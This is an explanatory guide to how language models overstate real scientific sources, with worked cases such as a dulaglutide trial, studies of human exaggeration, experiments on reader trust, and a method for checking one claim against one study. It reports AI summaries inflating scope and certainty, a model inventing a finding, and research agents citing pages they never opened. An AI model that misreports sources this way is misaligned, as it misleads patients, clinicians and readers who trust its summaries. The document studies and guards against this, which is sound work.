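# How language models overstate real sources, and how to catch it

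## What overstating a source means, and how it differs from inventing one

People use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarize scientific papers, reword findings for patients and write reports with citations. In doing so, the models often overstate a real source, which means they restate it in a way that is stronger or broader than the source supports. The source exists, it deals with the right subject, and most of what the model wrote about it is correct. A reader who only checks that the reference is real will find nothing wrong.

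*Once-Weekly Dulaglutide for the Treatment of Youths with Type 2 Diabetes* (2022), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reports a trial of an injected diabetes drug in patients aged 10 to 17. The researchers concluded that dulaglutide, at 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week, improved blood sugar control more than placebo through 26 weeks. They limited this conclusion to youths with type 2 diabetes who were being treated with or without metformin (a standard tablet) or long-acting insulin, and added that the drug had no effect on body-mass index. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) gave the abstract to Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B as part of a larger test of model summaries, reported in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. The model wrote that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with type 2 diabetes and improves their blood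 sugar control.

Dulaglutide did improve blood sugar in these patients, and nothing in the claim is plainly false. A reader can see the problem only by checking each part of the finding separately.

| Part of the finding | In the trial | In the model's sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | 154 patients aged 10 to under 18, BMI above the 85th percentile, on lifestyle changes alone or with metformin, with or without long-acting insulin | Youths with type 2 diabetes |
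| Intervention and comparison | 0.75 mg or 1.5 mg once a week, against placebo | Dulaglutide; no dose, no comparison |
| Outcome | Glycated hemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar; no difference in BMI; more gastrointestinal side effects than on placebo | Blood sugar control, plus "safe" |
| Size | Down 0.6 percentage points on the lower dose and 0.9 on the higher; up 0.6 on placebo | "Effective" |
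| Time | 26 weeks | None; present tense |
| Causal or correlational | Causal (random assignment, double-blind) | Causal |
| Certainty | "Was superior", unhedged | "Is", unhedged |

The missing comparison probably matters most. A doctor choosing between dulaglutide and another drug learns little from a trial against placebo, and "effective" on its own hides that the comparison was with placebo. The researchers make no claim about safety in their conclusion, but their abstract gives "safe" some support. They report more gut side effects on dulaglutide than on placebo, and a safety profile in line with the one in adults. But a harm that affects one patient in a thousand would most likely not appear in a trial of 154 people.

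"Treatment option" also leans toward advice, which a finding doesn't include. Peters and Chin-Yee count moving from description to recommendation as a separate kind of broadening, and one of their examples has nearly the same wording. Researchers had reported that a vein procedure for patients with limb-threatening poor circulation was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully. The model DeepSeek called it a safe and effective treatment option.

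The causal row and the last row did not change. A randomized trial supports causal language, so the model's use of it was justified, and the researchers had used no cautious wording that the model could drop. But the researchers' conclusion already leaves out the age limits and BMI requirement given in their methods. A summary that copied the conclusion word for word would omit them too, so it matters whether one compares a restatement with the conclusion or with the whole study.

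A text overstates a source when it makes one or more of these parts stronger or broader while the core of the finding stays true. Overstatement depends on what the source reported, so LLaMA's sentence would still overstate this trial even if later trials showed that dulaglutide is safe and effective for every teenager with type 2 diabetes.

### Scope, certainty and the words that carry them

The scope of a finding is the people, conditions, doses, comparisons and period it applies to. Overgeneralization is restating a finding so that it covers more cases than the source does. Most of the dulaglutide errors are of this kind.

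Overstatement often takes the form of a generic, a statement about a whole category with no quantity given, such as "statins reduce heart attacks". Peters and Chin-Yee's example is "children like sweets", which could mean some children, most of them or all, so the reader has to fill in the quantity. Generics are hard to refute because they allow exceptions, and one child who hates sweets doesn't disprove the claim. A change of tense can also broaden a claim. Replacing "lowered" with "lowers" turns a statement about what happened to a group of patients in a study into one about patients in general today.

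Peters and Chin-Yee grant that general statements are necessary in science where the evidence supports them, and that lay readers reasonably want to know what a result means for them now. But they hold that someone who asks for a summary of a text should get the scope of that text. They apply this standard strictly, even to a GPT-3.5 summary which said that caffeinated coffee "does not" significantly increase premature heartbeats, when the
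study found only that it did not result in significantly more of them. Some readers would accept that change, but the dulaglutide sentence loses much more of its source's scope.

Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds about a claim. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, distinguish it from factuality, which is whether the claim is true, and from calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Hedges such as "may", "suggests" and "in this sample" lower expressed certainty, and dropping even one can overstate a source. In a real chest X-ray report used in the paper, the radiologist listed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease as one possible explanation for extra empty space behind the breastbone. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased the report and attributed the space to the disease without any hedge. A clinician relying on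 the paraphrase could start treating a disease that the radiologist had only considered possible.

*Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hedges that express doubt about a number ("approximately 50 %"), about how widely a result holds ("mainly observed for") and about whether it holds at all ("possibly associated with"). The second kind limits a claim's scope as much as its certainty, with no clear line between the two.

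Causal status needs its own treatment, because hedges interact with it in a way that is easy to get wrong. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, built a scale for it. Above the levels for no statement and for an explicit denial of any relation, it runs like this, with wine and cancer as the example:

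- drinking wine "is associated with" more cancer
- it is "linked to" cancer risk
- it "might increase" the risk
- it "can increase" the risk
- it "increases" the risk

"Might increase" is a stronger claim than "is associated with", though it sounds less sure, because it is a hedged claim about cause. If a study only observed a correlation, it had no causal claim to hedge, so adding "could" or "may" to a causal sentence does not make it accurate.

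Wührl and colleagues give an example of a retelling that expressed less certainty than its source but still overstated it. The paper had reported that fathers' conversations about weight were correlated with dieting or unhealthy weight control among adolescents. The retelling said that parents who talk to kids about their weight "could" cause eating disorders, which made the claim causal and extended it to mothers and younger children. Models do this too, sometimes by changing a single verb. Researchers had found that, among women with a history of gestational diabetes, each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that each healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers" the risk. Peters and Chin-Yee list this as a change of tense, but the new verb also turned an association into an effect.

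### Invented findings

Fabrication, unlike overstatement, means inventing a source, or inventing a finding and attributing it to a real source. People confuse the second kind with overstatement because both cite a real source.

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, a November post, Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude in April to summarize a paper he wrote with Kirsten Jack in 2018. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had in fact run poetry workshops with two community groups, one in Manchester for people with mental health needs and one in Bristol for refugees and people seeking asylum, and analysed the participants' poems to learn what they knew and thought about environmental change. The study was qualitative and did not measure memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. The summary also got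 the year wrong. Illingworth noticed because the paper was his own. He writes that if it had been someone else's, he could not have known from the summary alone.

The paper contains no finding about memory, so a table like the one for dulaglutide isn't possible here. There is no narrower population or smaller effect on memory to compare with the model's version. A reader can tell an overstatement from a fabrication by searching the source for the passage that the model inflated, which won't exist if the finding was fabricated.

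Some cases are close to the border between overstatement and invention. Calling dulaglutide "safe" is an overstatement because the researchers recorded side effects. If they had recorded none, the same word would have been an invented finding. Illingworth uses "overclaim" for a summary that goes beyond a real source. He includes correlations reported as causes, which are overstatements by any definition. He also includes limitations that researchers raised about their own work and the summary presents as key findings. These are harder to classify and depend on how much of the limitation the summary keeps.

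One researcher reports that, in his own use, language models have more or less stopped inventing references but now overstate real sources. He offers this as his own experience.

### The same fault in press releases and news

Human writers were overstating research long before language models existed, and researchers have measured it. The studies below cover only human writers, so they can't tell us a model's error rate, but they show what overstatement looks like at scale and how hard it is to count.

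*Lost in Translation?* (Brechman, Lee and Cappella, 2009) compared 23 press releases about cancer genetics with the 71 news stories that followed. It found no clear trend toward more deterministic claims in the news, even though journalists usually get the blame for overstatement. It also found that press releases already left out qualifiers and used oversimplified phrases such as "fat gene". Because the comparison started at the press release, it could not show how far the releases differed from the papers.

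Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases and 668 related news stories with the original peer-reviewed articles. The releases covered health-related research and were issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011. Each percentage below includes only the releases or stories to which the question applied. For example, the question about causal claims applied only to correlational studies.

| Kind of exaggeration | Press releases with it | News stories with it, after an exaggerated release | News stories with it, after an unexaggerated release |
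| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More direct advice than in the paper | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger causal claim from correlational data | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Stronger inference to humans from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Most of the exaggeration was already in the press releases before journalists wrote their stories. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but the gaps are large. Exaggeration also brought little extra publicity. Among releases on correlational research, 57% of those with inflated causal claims got at least one news story, against 50% of the rest, a difference well within chance. Sumner and colleagues used the papers as their baseline, so they did not count any exaggeration by the scientists, and the true rates are probably higher.

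The rates vary by writer and year. For press releases from journals, which the same group studied in 2016, *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* cites lower rates, with 23% making unsupported recommendations and 21% treating correlations as causal. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* puts causal overstatement in press releases at 28% in 2014 and 13% in 2015, after the first Sumner paper was widely publicized. The confidence intervals overlap, and the paper's authors acknowledge that the drop may have other causes.

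Wührl and colleagues studied 800 pairs, each matching a single finding from a paper with its counterpart in science news or on Twitter. The papers covered medicine, psychology, biology and computer science, and the annotators had a degree in or near the field. The two versions differed in causal relation in 54% of pairs and in certainty in 60%, and the retelling was more general in 49%. The first two figures include changes toward caution. Among the news findings, 14.2% moved from correlation, or from an explicit denial of any relation, to causation. Certainty rose in 33.0% of the news pairs. Generality rose in 42.5% of them and fell in 28.5%; on Twitter it rose in 67.4%.

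Even the upward figures should be read with caution. Wührl and colleagues chose pairs whose content matched closely, then removed those with almost identical wording. This suits a study of distortion but raises the share of distorted pairs. The annotators also disagreed a lot. Their agreement beyond chance on causal relation was about 0.2, where 1 is perfect. They labelled each finding separately for causality and certainty, so two reasonable readings of the same claim could be counted as a change between paper and news.

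Belem and colleagues write in the introduction to their work on language models that around 30% of human-written findings are inflated as they pass through the media. They cite Brechman and colleagues, the 2016 Sumner study, and Wührl and colleagues. Wührl's figure for certainty is close to 30%. The abstract by Brechman and colleagues gives no such rate and reports no clear trend for news stories.

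## Why an overstated finding looks correct to readers

Most of an overstated summary is correct, and the correct parts are the ones a reader can check quickly. Each successful check makes the whole summary seem more reliable.

### What a spot-check confirms

A reader who opens the link can see from the page and title that the reference is real and is the right kind of paper. If the abstract reports the same effect, the reader can also see that the summary has not reversed the finding. These checks don't show which people the researchers studied, for how long, or what they compared the treatment with.

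Correct numbers can be especially reassuring. Suppose a model writes that dulaglutide lowers glycated hemoglobin by 0.9 percentage points in youths with type 2 diabetes. A reader who finds 0.9 in the paper will probably stop checking. But 0.9 was the drop on the higher dose after 26 weeks, and the drop on the lower dose was 0.6.

Even readers who check the evidence behind a citation may not notice that a claim is overstated. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) gives an example from a research agent, a model that searches for documents and writes a report with citations. The agent was asked how best to build models that handle both text and images. One method treats a picture as a string of tokens, small units that the model predicts one after another, as it does with words. Another, diffusion, starts from random noise and refines it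 into a picture. The agent concluded that tokens looked more promising and cited the paper on Emu3, a token-based model. In that paper, Emu3 beats SDXL, a diffusion model, in human evaluation, so a reader who followed the citation could reasonably accept the claim. But Emu3 scores below SDXL in a table in the same paper on GenEval, an automatic test of image generation, and results in another cited paper show that the agent's conclusion holds only under certain conditions. Singha Roy and colleagues point out that every cited document can support a claim that still omits the evidence against it in those documents.

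A false word is easier to catch than a missing qualifier because it gives the reader something to look up. If the model had written that dulaglutide helps adults, "adults" would clash with "youths" in the paper's title. When the model leaves out "26 weeks", no word in its sentence is wrong, and the reader has no hint that a period of time belongs there. People tend to check a summary by looking up its claims in the source. To find an omission, they have to read the source first and look for each of its conditions in the summary, but the summary was supposed to save them that reading.

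This is an argument about how checking works, and none of the experiments below tested it directly. They measured how broadly people read a sentence without a qualifier, and how much people trust an answer that has citations or sounds sure.

### How laypeople, scientists and models read the same conclusion

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, took 18 one-sentence conclusions from recent articles in leading psychology and medical journals. They wrote each one as a generic ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), in the past tense, and hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that". Each participant saw all 18 conclusions, six in each version, and rated them on five-point scales for generalizability (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), credibility, and impact (how likely the participant was to read more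 about the finding, share it or use it).

After exclusions, the sample had 432 people. There were 192 laypeople, defined as having at most an undergraduate degree, and 240 experts with graduate or professional degrees, mostly in psychology (57%) or biomedicine (27%). The team also put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 through their public websites and collected 50 responses from each, starting a new chat every time.

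Averaged over all groups, the past-tense versions scored 0.36 points lower on generalizability than the generics, and the hedged versions scored 0.30 lower. On credibility, the past-tense versions scored slightly higher than the generics (by 0.05 points), while the hedged versions scored 0.14 lower.

The groups differed more. The table shows how far each group's ratings of generics were from those of laypeople.

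| Group | Generalizability | Credibility | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.17 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 | −0.17 (not significant) |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 | +0.55 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 | +0.42 |

Before collecting data, Peters and colleagues predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings. But both models rated the generics higher than laypeople did on all three scales, and laypeople rated them higher than the psychologists and biomedical researchers did. Experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople, although those groups were small. This suggests that the caution comes from knowing a particular field's problems rather than from advanced education in general.

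Fifty chats with ChatGPT-5 show only how consistently one system answers, and Peters and colleagues treat the model ratings as learned patterns of response, not as beliefs. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related findings or scientific consensus, so some of its high ratings may be right. Because the study had no correct answer for how far each conclusion generalizes, it could measure disagreement between groups but cannot show which group was mistaken.

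Still, the disagreement means that readers can take two different claims from the same sentence. One of the 18 conclusions is that screening with low-dose CT "reduces mortality from lung cancer". A researcher who writes this knows whom the trial enrolled and may expect readers to know too. A lay reader sees only the sentence and is likely to apply it to more people. A model that copies the sentence exactly into a leaflet for patients therefore gives it to readers who, unlike researchers, don't allow for the trial's limits.

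Peters and colleagues conclude that psychologists notice how broad a generic is and distrust it for that reason. Psychologists' generalizability ratings fell by 0.49 points more than laypeople's did between the generic and the past-tense version. If scientists read generics more narrowly because their shared background supplied the limits the author left unstated, they should have rated generics and qualified claims about the same.

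Peters and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why researchers in the same fields still write generics: short word limits, an unconscious tendency to generalize, and a failure to notice that outsiders lack the context. They did not ask the researchers who wrote the 18 conclusions what they had meant, so the claim that those researchers meant them narrowly is an inference from how other researchers rated the sentences.

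Using the past tense doesn't close the gap between psychologists and laypeople either. The study's coefficients, added together, show that psychologists rated generics 0.32 points less generalizable than laypeople did, and past-tense conclusions about 0.81 points less. Laypeople still treated "reduced" as a claim about people in general. Restoring the past tense makes a summary more faithful to its source, but many lay readers may take much the same message from it.

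### What citations and confident wording do to trust

Overstated claims in AI answers often come with links. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested how links affect trust in a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults in spring 2024. Participants read answers to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control and adult vaccines, taken from AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates for some searches. They rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was. The researchers reversed the bias rating, then averaged all five into one score on a seven-point scale.

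One group saw answers with clickable references, and another saw the same text without them. The references raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.121 points. Both effects were statistically significant but small, and they were larger among people without a college degree.

Li and Aral then replaced one reference with a broken link in five of the answers, and with a working link to an irrelevant page in two others. Trust in answers with a bad link was only 0.021 points lower, a difference well within chance. This result is less certain for irrelevant links, where the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest loss of trust. People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each question, but the researchers found no evidence that the extra time helped them notice the bad links.

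Most of this experiment measured trust rather than error, because the text of the answers stayed the same when the links changed. Two of Google's answers were already wrong, so Li and Aral left them out of the comparison between good and bad links. The answer on fighting inflation included policies for fighting deflation, and it cited an article about how governments fight deflation. References significantly raised trust in this answer too. The answer on vaccines understated the scope of a recommendation. It said a booster every ten years was recommended for ages 19 to 26, but the cited article recommended it for a much wider age range. References made no significant difference to trust in this answer.

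Signs of doubt lowered trust. The researchers highlighted in orange the claims that conflicted with other evidence online, and told participants that the color meant Google had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Trust fell by 0.157 points with highlighting, more than references had added. According to the abstract, highlighting lowers trust "whether that confidence is high or low". But no group saw only high-confidence passages highlighted, so the experiment supports this only for displays that include some low-confidence marks. A writer who wants readers' trust therefore has a reason to leave out signs of doubt.

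Trust in an answer does harm only when it doesn't track whether the answer is correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the two match in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people in the US a model's answers to test questions, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, are old by now, but the study is mainly about the people reading the answers.

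Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations gave a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 59 to 60% of the time. Chance would be 50%. The models' own internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time, which shows that the models had information about their likely mistakes that was missing from their explanations.

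In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Participants were more confident in an answer when its explanation sounded surer. Longer explanations also raised their confidence, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People judged the answers better when the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers can use an informative hedge to judge an answer, so a model that drops one makes that harder.

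The questions were hard. The researchers chose them to cover all levels of model confidence, so the models got only 50 to 63% right, and most participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers. Each answer was either right or wrong, so this experiment can't show whether an overstated finding is harder to spot. It presumably is, because most of it is right.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how an answer's opening phrase affects whether people rely on it. People relied on answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Even "I would answer it's", which expresses hardly any confidence, reached 68%. These phrases describe the model's confidence in its own answer. A "may" in a research finding probably has a much weaker effect. Hedged conclusions in the study by Peters and colleagues lost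 only 0.14 points of credibility, though the two studies measured different things.

A reader can trust an answer without changing their beliefs. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports an experiment on AI answers that differed in detail and confidence. Participants' beliefs did not change in 22.1% of cases and changed at least a little in the rest. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the change came from the wording. Participants also often misidentified the position an answer took.

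*Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes how a belief taken from a model might last. A person adopts the belief because of what the model wrote, acts on it, and keeps reasoning from it long after the conversation. Because beliefs are connected, it can also change their other beliefs. If this account is right, readers who later learn that a finding was overstated may still hold the conclusions they drew from it. The paper is conceptual and includes no experiment, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

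### When a general statement is warranted

Generics have advantages over the alternatives. Peters and colleagues asked participants how they would report a statistically significant result with a medium effect. One objected that a writer "doesn't need any study at all" to claim that a treatment might work. Another worried that "was effective" could suggest that the treatment had since stopped working. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic in 52% of its responses and often defended it as the easiest version for non-experts to understand and use.

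Only 6% of the human participants chose the generic. Most (64%) chose "this study suggests", and DeepSeek gave the same answer in 56% of its responses. But the question was about a single finding, and generics are much easier to justify when a sentence reports what a whole field has established. If many trials in people like the patient have consistently shown that statins prevent heart attacks, a doctor can tell the patient "statins reduce heart attacks". The present tense is accurate there because the claim is about patients now, and listing every trial's entry criteria would only obscure it.

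The defense fails for a summary of one study, because the reader asked what that study found. It also fails if the missing condition would change what the reader does, as when the reader is older than anyone in the trial. Peters and colleagues warn that a generic can hide differences between individuals even when a large body of evidence supports it. Studies that find no effect are also less likely to be published, so the published studies behind a generic may look more consistent than the full evidence is.

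Writers can usually state a finding's scope and still be easy to read. One of the 18 conclusions is that a vaccine is safe and highly effective "in children aged 2-71 months". The sentence is in the present tense and easy to follow, and those five words specify which children the finding covers. Peters and colleagues did not compare conclusions with and without such a phrase, so whether it would make lay readers apply the finding less broadly is untested.

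## Checking one claim against one study by hand

A proper check starts from the study, because omissions don't show in the summary. The reader isolates the claim, finds the passage in the study that bears on it, compares the two part by part, looks for results the claim omits, and rewrites the claim as strongly as the study supports. If the claim fails early, the later steps are usually unnecessary.

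### Isolating the claim

It helps to copy the claim out as one sentence with one finding in it, because summaries often combine several findings and only some of them may hold. For example, one sentence in *AI summaries of scientific research oversimplify findings*, a notice on the science news site Scimex, makes at least three claims about the study by Peters and Chin-Yee. The first is that the researchers analysed 4,900 chatbot summaries of abstracts, which is nearly right, though 600 of the summaries were of full articles. The second is that chatbots were five times more likely than human experts to overgeneralize, which takes longer to check. The third, which is only implied, is that this result came from all 4,900 summaries. That is wrong, because the comparison with experts used only the 600.

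It helps to replace vague words in the claim with what an ordinary reader would take them to mean. If the claim is about "chatbots", most people will think of the ones they use today.

This step fails when splitting the sentence leaves no finding. For example, "AI is ruining science communication" is an opinion that no single study could confirm. A short sentence that reports one result doesn't need splitting.

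### Opening the study

The check should use the paper itself, because abstracts leave out most of the methods and sometimes claim more than the article does. Press releases often exaggerate, as Sumner's group found. A link in a model's answer is weak evidence that the model read the page. Singha Roy and colleagues logged what two research agents did while writing 65 reports each. The one running on GPT Luna 5.6 opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and the one running on Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%).

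It's better to use the published version if there is one. Peters and Chin-Yee's accepted manuscript gives one result as 33 summaries out of 200, or 15.5%, while the journal's version has the correct 16.5%. In another of the manuscript's tables, the asterisks that distinguish broadened claims from narrowed ones are the wrong way round for added recommendations. These errors are small, but anyone who quoted the draft would have repeated them.

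A news story sometimes comes out before the study it reports. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025) appeared on 16 April, two weeks before the journal published the study, and one reader commented that the link to the paper didn't work.

This step fails if the checker stops at a press release, a news story or another paper's one-line mention of the study instead of continuing to the paper with the data. If only the abstract is available, the checker should limit the claim to what the abstract supports and name the abstract as the source.

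A reader can often reject a claim from the abstract alone, for example when the claim is about patients but the researchers tested mice. Confirming a claim usually requires reading beyond the abstract, unless the claim is as modest as "researchers have tested whether chatbots broaden scientific findings".

### Finding the passage

A reader can search the paper for the number in the claim, or for the outcome if the claim has no number. It helps to read the results and tables before the discussion, where researchers interpret their findings and often write more freely.

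Sometimes the study contains no matching passage. In a blog post about the same study, Gaskell (2025) writes that ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek overstated findings more than "their older versions" did. The study included older GPT models but only one version of DeepSeek, so it has no such result for DeepSeek. The claim about DeepSeek is therefore a fabrication rather than an overstatement, though probably an innocent one.

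In other cases the passage exists, but the rest of the paper complicates it. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* reports that six of the ten models systematically exaggerated. Peters and Chin-Yee write that summaries from six models were significantly more likely than the original abstracts to contain generalized conclusions, their term for conclusions that are generic, in the present tense or phrased as advice. But because they ran several analyses, they set a stricter threshold for significance in their methods section, 0.025 instead of the usual 0.05. A p value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if there were no real difference. For ChatGPT-4.5, one of the six, it is 0.047, so only five models meet the stricter threshold.

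The university repeated the paper correctly, so the problem is in the paper, and a reader would see it only by comparing the table with the methods. For a passing mention of the study, finding the sentence about six models would have been enough. A writer who bases an argument on "six of ten" should check the table too.

### Comparing the two versions

Put the claim next to the passage and compare each part of the finding. Some differences between them are harmless.

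| Part | What a failure looks like | A difference that is usually harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | "Patients", for adults already in hospital | A shorter name for the same group |
| Comparison | "Works better", with no alternative named | Leaving out a comparison that the previous sentence gave |
| Outcome | "Prevents heart disease", for a drop in cholesterol | A plain name for the same measure |
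| Size | A number from one dose, subgroup or model, given as the overall result | Rounding |
| Time | "Prevents", for a result over 90 days | Leaving out a period that the text gave nearby |
| Causal verb | "Lowers", for "was associated with" | "Lowered", for a randomized trial that found a reduction |
| Certainty | A missing "may" | One hedge replaced by another of similar strength |
| Recommendation | "Should", where the researchers gave no advice | Advice that the researchers gave themselves |

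A check can give a mixed result, as it does for one of the pairs Peters and Chin-Yee printed. Researchers compared aspirin with enoxaparin, an injected drug that prevents blood clots, in patients having a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis. Patients given aspirin had a significantly higher rate of clots with symptoms within 90 days. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that the study "suggests that enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin" at preventing such clots after hip or knee replacement.

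The model's sentence keeps the comparison and the outcome but leaves out the 90-day period and osteoarthritis. Leaving out osteoarthritis matters because people also have hips replaced after a fracture. The model also added a hedge that the researchers hadn't used, so its sentence is both broader and less certain than the source. Neither version gives the size of the difference.

In another pair, the model's wording is much closer to the source. Researchers reported that among adults with obesity, weight-loss surgery "was associated" with fewer obesity-related cancers and cancer deaths than no surgery. DeepSeek kept the patients, the comparison, both outcomes and the cautious verb, but changed "was" to "is". Peters and Chin-Yee list this as an example of overgeneralization. A strict checker would change the tense back, but for most purposes I doubt the difference would affect what a reader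 does.

A model's recommendation needs a careful look when the researchers made a weaker one themselves. In a study of people with cardiovascular disease, the researchers wrote that their results supported using the Mediterranean diet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that doctors and patients should consider it "as a preferred dietary approach". The researchers did support the diet, but the word "preferred" ranks it above others.

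A quick comparison is enough when the claim repeats the study's conclusion almost word for word and no one will act on it. Every part of the claim needs checking if it includes a number or advice, or ranks one option above another.

### Looking for what the claim omits

A claim can match its passage in every part and still mislead because of a result elsewhere in the paper. The first thing to look for is null results, where the researchers tested for an effect and found no clear sign of one. Searching for "no significant", "did not differ" and "no evidence" finds most of them. The next thing to read is the limitations, usually near the end.

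In one abstract used by Peters and Chin-Yee, researchers reported testing both climate disinformation and "inoculations", messages meant to protect people against it. The disinformation affected people's beliefs, and the researchers found almost no evidence that the inoculations protected them. The sentence Peters and Chin-Yee quote from ChatGPT's summary covers only the disinformation's effect. Someone planning a campaign against disinformation would also need the finding about inoculations.

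A restatement can also overstate a null result. According to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Claude "performed well on all testing criteria". Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the Claude models and the original abstracts. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet put a generalized conclusion in 40 of its 100 summaries, compared with 20 of the abstracts. The p value was 0.064, so the test did not rule out chance, but it also did not show that the model's summaries were as narrow as the abstracts.

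A claim fails the check if it omits a result that would change what the reader concludes. The check can be brief for a narrow claim that reports one result with its conditions, because the study's findings on other questions rarely affect it.

### Rewriting the claim

The last step is to write the strongest sentence that the study supports. Too much caution also misreports the source, and a checker who has just found three missing conditions is tempted to add "may" and "possibly" everywhere.

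A fair sentence for the clot study is: "After hip or knee replacement for osteoarthritis, patients given enoxaparin had fewer symptomatic clots within 90 days than patients given aspirin." This is narrower than LLaMA's sentence. It also drops "suggests", because the researchers stated this result without a hedge.

The writer can then replace the old sentence with the new one and check whether the paragraph's argument still works. If it doesn't, the argument depended on the overstatement, and the writer needs better evidence or a smaller conclusion. Often one added phrase is enough, and the rest of the paragraph can stay.

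### How 73% became "inaccurate conclusions"

The study by Peters and Chin-Yee is a good worked example because people repeated its findings about overstatement in stronger and broader terms. Utrecht University, where Peters works, wrote that models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases when asked to summarize a paper.

The number comes from one line in the paper's table. Peters and Chin-Yee gave 100 abstracts from medical journals to LLaMA 3.3 70B and told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. Generalized conclusions appeared in 93 of its summaries and in 20 of the abstracts, a difference of 73 percentage points.

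So the 73% figure describes one model under one prompt. The same model's figure was 69 when asked simply for a summary and 56 when told to work step by step. Across the three Claude models and their prompts, the figures ran from −1 to 20. The −1 was for Claude 2, which wrote generalized conclusions in 19 summaries, one fewer than in the abstracts. The words "up to" keep the university's sentence technically true, but a reader will remember 73% and apply it to chatbots in general.

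An article in Stuff (2025), written by an author of the study, gives rates "as high as 73 per cent for some models". It correctly calls these overgeneralizations, but only one model reached 73%. The next highest rates were 67% for DeepSeek and 60% for ChatGPT-4o.

The paper's abstract has a different problem. A sentence that begins by mentioning prompts for accuracy gives a range of 26 to 73% for DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3, but the 26% is DeepSeek's figure for the plain prompt. When Peters and Chin-Yee prompted for accuracy, the three models' figures were 60, 67 and 73%, so the natural reading of the sentence makes the models look better than they were.

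The claim also changed the outcome, because "inaccurate conclusions" sounds like false conclusions. Peters and Chin-Yee compared each summary with its original text and counted the summary as generalized if it contained even one conclusion of the relevant kind. They did not judge whether the evidence warranted the broader claims. Changing "was associated" to "is associated" could be enough for a summary to count, and the new sentence might well be true.

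The university can reasonably defend the word "inaccurate", because a summary is supposed to keep the scope of its text, and Peters and Chin-Yee also write of "generalization accuracy". Grawitch writes in the subtitle of *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake depends on what summaries are for. But a news page for the public has to allow for readers who will take "inaccurate" to mean "wrong", and the university could have avoided the problem by writing "broader than the original".

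The corrected claim is weaker in some ways, but 73% is if anything a low estimate of how often this model, under the accuracy prompt, broadened a narrow abstract. Twenty of the 100 abstracts already had a generalized conclusion, so the model could introduce one only in the other 80. It did so in 73 of those, or 91%.

### How "nearly five times" lost its comparison

The other widely repeated result, that model summaries are nearly five times more likely than human ones to contain broad claims, rests on a smaller part of the study. Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarize 100 full articles from medical journals. They compared these summaries with expert summaries of the same articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service that summarizes medical research for doctors. The odds ratio was 4.85, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.06 to 7.70.

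Almost every retelling lost something different.

| Where | The comparison as worded | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract by Peters and Chin-Yee | LLM summaries and human-authored science summaries | No model names, no mention of medicine or of experts; odds ratio kept |
| News release quoted by Scimex | "Some chatbots" and human summaries | Odds ratio gone; the result now seems to come from all 4,900 summaries |
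| Scimex's own summary | Chatbots and human experts | "Experts" restored; "some" and "nearly" gone |
| Live Science | ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek, and human experts | Llama added, though it was not in this comparison |
| Gaskell | Human writers, "five times less likely" to make the mistake | Any human writer; a broad claim is now a mistake |
| Singha Roy and colleagues | LLM summaries and human-written ones | No odds ratio; present tense; "overgeneralize" |

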